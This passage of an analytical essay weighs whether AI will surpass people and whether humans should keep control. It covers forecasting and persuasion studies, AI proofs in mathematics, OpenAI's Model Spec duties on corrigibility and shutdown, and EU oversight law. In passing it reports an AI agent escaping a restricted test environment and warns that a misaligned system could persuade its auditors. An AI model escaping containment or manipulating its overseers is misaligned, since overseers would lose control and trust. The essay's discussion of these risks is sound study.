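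ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. That year, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* also found that experts did better than AI on 464 questions, although AI had passed the ordinary crowd. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

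This happened sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

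Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their views. It also suspected AI systems of copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested this suspicion on all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had evaluated by August. None, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it received. This weakens the case that the AI systems exercise independent judgement, but it doesn't show that the humans did any better.

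The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by recruiting people for each tournament. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 in which ten professional forecasters and 173 AI bots answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts or comments. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on separate questions.

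A question on which the bots gave the actual outcome probability p_bots and the professionals gave it p_pros scores

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

If the bots gave 60 percent to something that happened and the professionals gave it 75 percent, the bots score about −22. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

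| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' | Statistically significant human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | about 18% lower | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1% lower | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower | no |

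Some people still forecast better than any single bot. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Bots have also climbed the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 a bot led the summer cup and others held four more of the top ten places, and de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI was now close to human performance. He works with a company that makes one of the bots.

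The prediction therefore still stands in December 2026, since AI has matched trained teams but not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect a tie if people are near the irreducible error, but AI would also tie with people for a while if it were on its way to passing them. The coming tournaments will help to distinguish these possibilities, but their questions cover everything from petrol prices to elections and resolve within months, so the results will be weak evidence about forecasting geopolitics over several years. A tie is enough for forecasters to lose their jobs if the bot is cheaper.

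The two have since made the prediction harder to refute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they explain that the irreducible error is not fixed, because better polling or AI-assisted research can lower it. People can also use the improved tools. Their real claim is that huge amounts of computation bring a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

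### The persuasion prediction

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor stress "against their own interest" because in many experiments people who are persuaded lose nothing, or only a small bonus that goes to charity. Such experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

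Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave mixed results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) traced largely to differences in context. The strongest evidence came in June 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among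 people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The gap between them and the AI shrank to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the experimenters made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 almost at once.

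This result undercuts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They described speed as the main human limitation and thought it irrelevant in most areas, but AI's advantage in these conversations seems to come from speed and volume. The study also didn't compare AI with debaters who wrote with AI's help, which is the comparison they consider fair. A person with such help might have matched the AI, most likely by sending text the AI had written.

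In the last experiment AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, but in another test with real money AI advice made no clear difference to giving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants said how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who had discussed it with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to another person gave £28.30, and those without advice gave £30.40, differences small enough to be chance. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But nobody had told either kind of adviser to persuade, and when advisers suggested an amount, both kinds averaged about £36. Trusted AI advice can therefore leave behaviour unchanged,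 but AI could still be very persuasive when someone instructs it to be.

Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so neither experiment settles whether the prediction is correct. A direct test would have a trained person and an AI compete at talking people into something harmful to them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) observes that most research has studied persuasion towards true conclusions. The prediction as worded has not been refuted, but the broader hope that expert humans would remain as persuasive as AI has failed, at least in text. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that control would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

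### Why mathematics went first

AI has advanced fastest in fields that lack the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The mathematician Terence Tao set out the reasons in October 2026, in a year when AI was solving famous open problems. Mathematics, according to Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, has three features that suit machine learning:

- Anyone can verify an answer objectively. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean.
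- The work is fully digital. A proof needs no laboratory, no physical object and no data from the outside world.
- Good data are plentiful, because an enormous amount of the research literature is available online.

AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of other applications. By contrast, Tao finds AI's performance inadequate on tasks that are subjective, depend on dealing with the real world or have little data to learn from. He also notes that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation.

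Being able to check answers matters for using AI as well as for training it. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao says that the amount of automation people can profitably use is roughly proportional to how strict their checking is. No program can certify that an unemployment ruling is right, even though a ruling is as digital as a proof and the agency has old cases to learn from. Nevada therefore has to rely on its staff's judgement, which is slow and open to dispute.

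Tao's conditions are better at explaining which fields AI will change first than at identifying any it will never change, because people can digitize records, companies can collect data, and engineers can devise automatic checks for work that has none. Forecasting already meets the conditions fairly well, since events eventually prove each forecast right or wrong, and AI has caught up there.

Some expect people to remain indispensable even in mathematics. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which holds that human expertise will remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas and assessing whether AI's results are reliable. The role of people in assessing reliability is already changing, because the proof assistant Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. People then need to confirm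 only that the formal statement means what they intended.

### Can AI do the adapting?

Unlike earlier technologies, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or teach the workers their new jobs, so people had to do both, and it took them decades. If fitting a technology into an organisation is mostly mental work, AI may speed up its own adoption, and the history of electricity would then be a poor guide to its pace.

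In 2025 people were still doing much of this work. OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its products, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites as a sign that adoption takes effort. Some delays would remain even if AI took over the engineers' work. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology because institutions are hard to reform, even when everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising. Experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, are slow because societies limit the risks they allow. The objection is therefore strongest for software and office work and weakest where law or physical experiments limit the speed of change.

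The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, raised a related objection about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had given it little attention. They replied in the guide that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and better design cannot remove them. In September 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it, but their reply depends instead on the obstacles staying in place. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external", which mixes a forecast with a recommendation. Permissions, laws and access controls limit AI only while people keep them, and a government or company that fears falling behind may drop them.

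Alexander also objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mainly from tools and training, and that they had never claimed biology had perfected it. This answers the objection, but the problem from chess returns if a tool does all the forecasting.

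Others think the word "normal" is misleading. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions how the word can apply to the advanced systems that the essay allows for, which would transform society even if they fell short of some definition of human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why some readers accept the essay, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

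A more serious difficulty is knowing what would count against the view. The guide says neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds, because the argument is about how slowly effects follow from capabilities. That means only evidence about products and adoption can refute it, and such evidence may arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to supply evidence of their own. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning of when systems become capable enough to transform whole fields. In February 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, introduced a paper that measures the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably.

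### How long the view is meant to last

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI will always need people. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they do not say that progress will stop there. About what comes after that, they write, "We do not know." They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

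The 2025 guide repeats this passage and concedes that parts of the framework may eventually need revising. The essay therefore gives grounds for comfort over some decades at most, and only if institutions use that time to keep AI's power in check. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because their view and the superintelligence view rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society.

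## The view that people should decide even where AI is better

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting human control weaken as AI improves. Others think people should make some decisions no matter how good AI becomes. Suppose Nevada's AI tool made fewer mistakes on unemployment appeals than the referees who sign its rulings. On this view, the state should still keep the referees, because it owes claimants more than an accurate ruling. Someone should also be accountable for the ruling, the claimant should be able to contest it, and the public should govern the system that produced it.

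### Answering, contesting and governing

When a referee wrongly refuses a claim, the state can ask her to explain herself, and can retrain or dismiss her. None of this would mean anything to a piece of software. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot foresee what they will do and their operators cannot fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame either. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons. He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can be fairly blamed, and that armies should not use weapons for which nobody can be held responsible.

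The law can close part of this gap without putting a person in charge of each decision. It can make a company pay for harm its system causes, regardless of fault, as it does with owners of dangerous animals. Blame is harder to assign, and adding a human decider helps only if that person has real control. A referee who signs what a far better machine has written, and who would usually be wrong to overrule it, is a convenient scapegoat. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a named official answer for the decision to use the system, but a weaker reason to have a person decide every case.

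Contesting a decision requires reasons, a chance to reply and somebody able to change the result. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments, with an impartial decision-maker who explains the outcome. A machine could do some of this well, since it can give reasons at any hour and consider any number of replies. But an appeal from a machine to a copy of itself is hardly independent, and sometimes the claimant objects to the rule itself, which nobody wrote with her circumstances in mind. A person can make an exception and defend it publicly. It is less clear whether a different AI system could do the same, and the argument from contestability holds only if it could not.

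The argument from self-government applies however capable machines become. The political philosopher David Estlund put its central idea in a question to experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Adults may refuse an operation that their doctors rightly recommend, and voters may choose a policy that most economists think is worse. In the same way, people who lived under wise decisions made by AI would have lost something if they had no say in them. Yet self-governing countries constantly delegate decisions, for example to central banks. The argument supports people's power to choose who decides, set the terms, and take the decision back, but it does not by itself require a human to approve each decision.

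### The terawatt fusion plant

Amit Sahai (2026), a computer scientist, tests the idea on a single enormous decision in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He imagines that an AI system has designed a fusion power plant that would generate electricity by a method no human had conceived of, and that robots are ready to build it. The plant would produce one terawatt, which is about the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors and more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use.

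The AI might also supply a proof that the plant is safe. Sahai sees no reason for people to repeat work that a machine does more reliably, including proofs. But he writes that "a theorem can only exist within a model." A safety proof might show that the plant never releases more than a certain amount of energy, provided that the fuel obeys certain equations, the walls keep their strength up to a certain temperature, and the controls respond within a certain time. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that this conclusion follows from the assumptions, but only evidence about the materials can show that real walls stay strong after ten years inside a reactor.

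Engineers have made correct calculations from incomplete models before. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made sure it could bear the steady pressure of a strong wind. Their model left out how wind can make a flexible deck twist further with each swing. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour tore it apart.

Sahai wants communities of people to understand, before anyone approves the plant, why the design works and what justifies confidence in its safety. They would need to know how to contain a failure, what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down, how its materials will behave, and how well experiments support the model. They would also have to work out what else to ask, without decades of experience with similar plants. Sahai pictures many research groups, each spending a term or a year on a set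 of AI's ideas, and a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people to call on for such decisions. He answers the objection that AI will let fewer people do this work by saying that deep understanding takes time and that human biology limits how far anyone can hurry it.

AI could also take over these questions by planning the experiments, estimating how wrong the model might be and then deciding whether to build. Sahai calls this "a serious position." He replies that decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understands, and that people must keep the ability to weigh alternatives and choose what kind of world to build. His reply appeals to self-government and doesn't show that people would choose better, so someone who cares only about safe, cheap electricity can consistently reject it.

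Most citizens do not understand today's reactors either, and they rely on engineers who do. Sahai asks only that some human community understand the plant. This still gives the public some protection, because engineers don't want to live near a disaster either, and rival engineers can follow their reasoning and object. Several AI systems could also check one another, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether the systems agreed for good reasons or because they had learned from the same data.

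Sahai expects people to reach their understanding with AI's help, which is a weak point in his plan. If a community learns the physics from the same AI whose design it is judging, it may learn only what favours that design. AI out-argued elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so feeling convinced would be poor evidence of having understood. Communities would need explanations from sources independent of the AI that produced the design, and experiments they could run themselves.

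### What OpenAI has promised

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which is working towards superintelligence, has taken a similar position. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that he wrote on X in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence." He added that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, and he rejected a future in which people only do tasks that AI considers worth rewarding. Altman wrote "should"; the phrase "must never" comes from a critic's summary. His statement is about what people ought to do, and is not a promise about what OpenAI will do.

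OpenAI went further on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

Part of this is a concern about safety, which people can share without valuing self-government. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. An accidental handover would be an engineering failure, but a deliberate one, perhaps made because AI governs better, tests the view that people should decide anyway. Altman called handing over control a "terrible idea." In August he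 had also warned against control by a few companies. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI…* (2026) explains that he wanted social choices to steer AI's direction.

OpenAI has written some of this into its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its GPT models should behave. The version of October 29, 2026 has a new section on oversight, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). GPT must remain "corrigible," or open to correction. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and stop work when they tell it to. It must not hide relevant information, evade monitoring or undermine people's control of future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through a legitimate channel. No instruction in a conversation can cancel these duties,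 because OpenAI gave them the highest of the Spec's five levels of priority.

One reason the section gives is that GPT's judgement may be wrong even when GPT is confident, so it should not take precedence over legitimate human decisions. That reason would weaken if the model did judge better. Another reason, which would hold up better, appears in an OpenAI passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, or what a future society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment." For example, GPT may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction that the user will have second thoughts as the user's decision.

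The Spec puts duties on the model and none on people. It preserves people's ability to step in, but it doesn't ensure that a person decides anything, because nobody has to examine GPT's work. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes. A model that never resists its owner keeps that owner in control, and the public governs itself only if it can hold the owner to account. The duties are also still partly an aspiration, since OpenAI admits that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," as quoted in the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

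### What the law requires of the human

European law goes beyond voluntary promises, but it seldom requires a person to make the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result, so a human often becomes involved after the decision, when the person asks.

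Adding a token human reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score, even if the lender formally makes the decision. Under these rules, a referee in the same position as Nevada's would have to consider each case properly.

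Under Article 14 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

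These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions largely by themselves. Many agents do not count as high-risk.

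The AI Act exempts military systems, and international rules on autonomous weapons do not exist yet. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing such rules, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

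The Geneva decision therefore does not yet require anything of soldiers, although the existing laws of war oblige commanders to protect civilians whatever weapon they use. The drafters could require a person to approve each target, or only require a commander to limit where, when and against what a weapon may act. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is vague enough to allow either.

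### The price in lives and money

If AI is better at a task, keeping people in charge of it does harm. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars would halve that number, a law requiring human drivers would cause about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year.

Delaying Sahai's fusion plant so that people could study it could lead to many deaths. Running all year, the plant would produce 8,760 terawatt-hours. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. If the plant replaced only coal, each year of delay would lead to roughly 220,000 deaths. A year of human study would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of an accident killing 10 million people by more than about two percentage points. But if the AI had already assessed the risk better than people could,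 the study might not reduce it at all, and people would gain only understanding from the delay.

Defenders of human decision can reply that people may delegate. A parliament that allows driverless cars has made one human decision about millions of journeys, and it can reverse that decision. Where people agree on the aim, as they do about reducing road deaths, delegating avoids most of the harm of insisting on human decisions when AI is better. But the decision has to be reversible in practice. Repealing the law will change little if nobody can still drive or run a benefits office.

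They can also ask what "better" means. A benefits tool that refuses fewer valid claims may pay more invalid ones, and no amount of intelligence can settle how to weigh one error against the other, so lawmakers have to decide. This reply is sound for decisions about aims, but it doesn't help when everyone wants the same thing and the machine achieves it more often. Defenders also can't assume that adding a person will catch the machine's errors. Sahai acknowledges that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision.

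People who hold this view must, then, sometimes accept worse outcomes. Societies already do so when they let patients refuse treatment that would save them. But such a patient mainly risks their own life, whereas a state that insists on human surgeons endangers people who would rather have the machine. The case for letting people decide is therefore strongest for a few large choices about how everyone will live, such as whether to build the terawatt plant. For routine decisions about individuals, Article 22 suggests an arrangement that sacrifices less, in which the machine decides and a person steps in for anyone who asks.

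### Competitors who drop the rule

People can agree that humans should decide and still end up in a world where they don't. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, argues that the human agency Altman defends is already largely an illusion. Programmers are free to refuse AI tools, he argues, but colleagues who use the tools will outperform them and get the promotions, and OpenAI itself encourages people to use its products as much as possible. O'Shei offers no figures, and his claim that those who refuse "will be fired" is too sweeping. But the mechanism is real, because individually reasonable choices can together produce a result that nobody chose.

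AI companies face the same pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost." Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman now want all leading developers to accept shared limits, so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

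OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word of a text with N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but perplexity doesn't measure that. Two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in how easily people can follow their actions. The proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen if they didn't.

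Without a checker or a penalty, the proposal relies on goodwill. A company that cares only about profit keeps a rule when

p × F > g

where p is the chance that someone catches a breach, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. European law does supply penalties. The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties will be €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for all but smaller firms. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would risk €30 million. If authorities caught one breach in ten, its expected fine would be at most €3 million, and it would come out ahead if it saved €5 million by having its reviewers sign without reading. Catching such a breach is hard, because a careless signature looks the same as a careful one.

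Supporters of human decision can point out that every rule against a profitable wrong once faced this problem. Child labour was profitable, yet governments drove it out of most factories in rich countries with laws and inspections. This is a fair answer where one authority can bind all the competitors. It is much less reassuring about rival armies, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't. Inspectors can count chemical weapons, but a drone that needs human approval may look exactly like one that acts alone, and its owner could switch it between the two with a software update.

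## The view that AI will exceed people and outgrow their help

Rivalry between companies and between armies is also part of the case that AI will outgrow human help altogether. People who make this case do not have to think that AI is already better than people at everything. They argue in five steps that it is likely to become so:

1. The human brain is a physical object, so general intelligence is physically possible.
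2. Machines can be faster and larger than brains, and people can copy them, so AI need not stop at human level.
3. Critics have repeatedly named things that machines would never do, and machines have then done them.
4. AI is beginning to speed up its own development.
5. Competition rewards whoever removes the slow human step.

The argument from the brain is hard to deny, but it proves little by itself. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and no known law of physics limits its abilities to living tissue. Even if Penrose is right that the brain depends on undiscovered physics, engineers might one day use that physics too. Landgrebe and Smith also treat the brain as a physical system, but they think nobody can work out how to build its equal, so the dispute is about what engineers can discover. General intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how to build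 it, although that took hundreds of millions of years.

Brains also have limits that machines lack. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which restricts brain size, and nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second. The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than their size or speed. Training a surgeon takes over a decade and produces one surgeon, whereas a company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies of it the same day. But the copies share every flaw, so they are less useful than thousands of independent experts for catching mistakes.

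Critics are still naming things that AI cannot do. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts a fellow researcher's claim that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has independently posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any mathematician has done so either. Enthusiasts have also been wrong. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. This history is evidence against claims that a limit is permanent, but it doesn't reliably show when AI will overcome one.

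### Mathematics in 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are the main evidence that it can exceed people at difficult mental work. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was solved exactly six months later.

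The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, an OpenAI model proved in September that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without an outside force was still open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing to produce the 166-page solution, which its model also verified in Lean.

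The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. It states that wherever ζ(s) = 0, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to x never strays from a certain smooth formula by more than a constant times √x × ln x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula is off by only 38,263.

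In August, staff at Anthropic asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude quickly gave up and turned to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros the hypothesis concerns have real part 1/2, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2 percent. It recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two Anthropic mathematicians examined them. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

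On November 20 Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to get through it. Computers checked it in about a day, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it met four conditions:

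- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

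Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check with Claude's help. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second, independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

### What people contributed

People still contributed a good deal to the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the letter announcing it, in which Alpöge describes setting the direction. He wanted to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. But he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." As an example, he gives Claude's suggestion to apply a construction called a theta lift √X times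 in a row to control a sum of length X. He expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The work also relied on people who took no part in it. The argument develops one by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the problem, and volunteers had spent years writing Mathlib. The Navier–Stokes solution built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University give conflicting accounts of what Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed to that solution. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since announced a stronger result.

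The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, concludes that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the system for months. Claude's failure in August fits this view, but the guidance was not the only thing that had changed by November. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that Alpöge used an unreleased model, which may have been stronger than the one that failed in August. Nobody has reported running the same model without Alpöge, so how necessary his guidance was remains unknown.

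Nobody has read the whole proof or understands it well yet. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Luke Sernau and collaborators have cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight, which this one has not done. That lack of insight is a good reason for mathematicians to keep studying the proof, but it doesn't show that AI needed more help to settle the question.

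People may also be losing the job of checking that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about which algebraic formulas are hard to compute. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports, quoting Anthropic's paper, that the match between its formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers." If two companies finish on the same day and only one waits for a human reader, that company will publish second.

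### Aaronson and Yudkowsky

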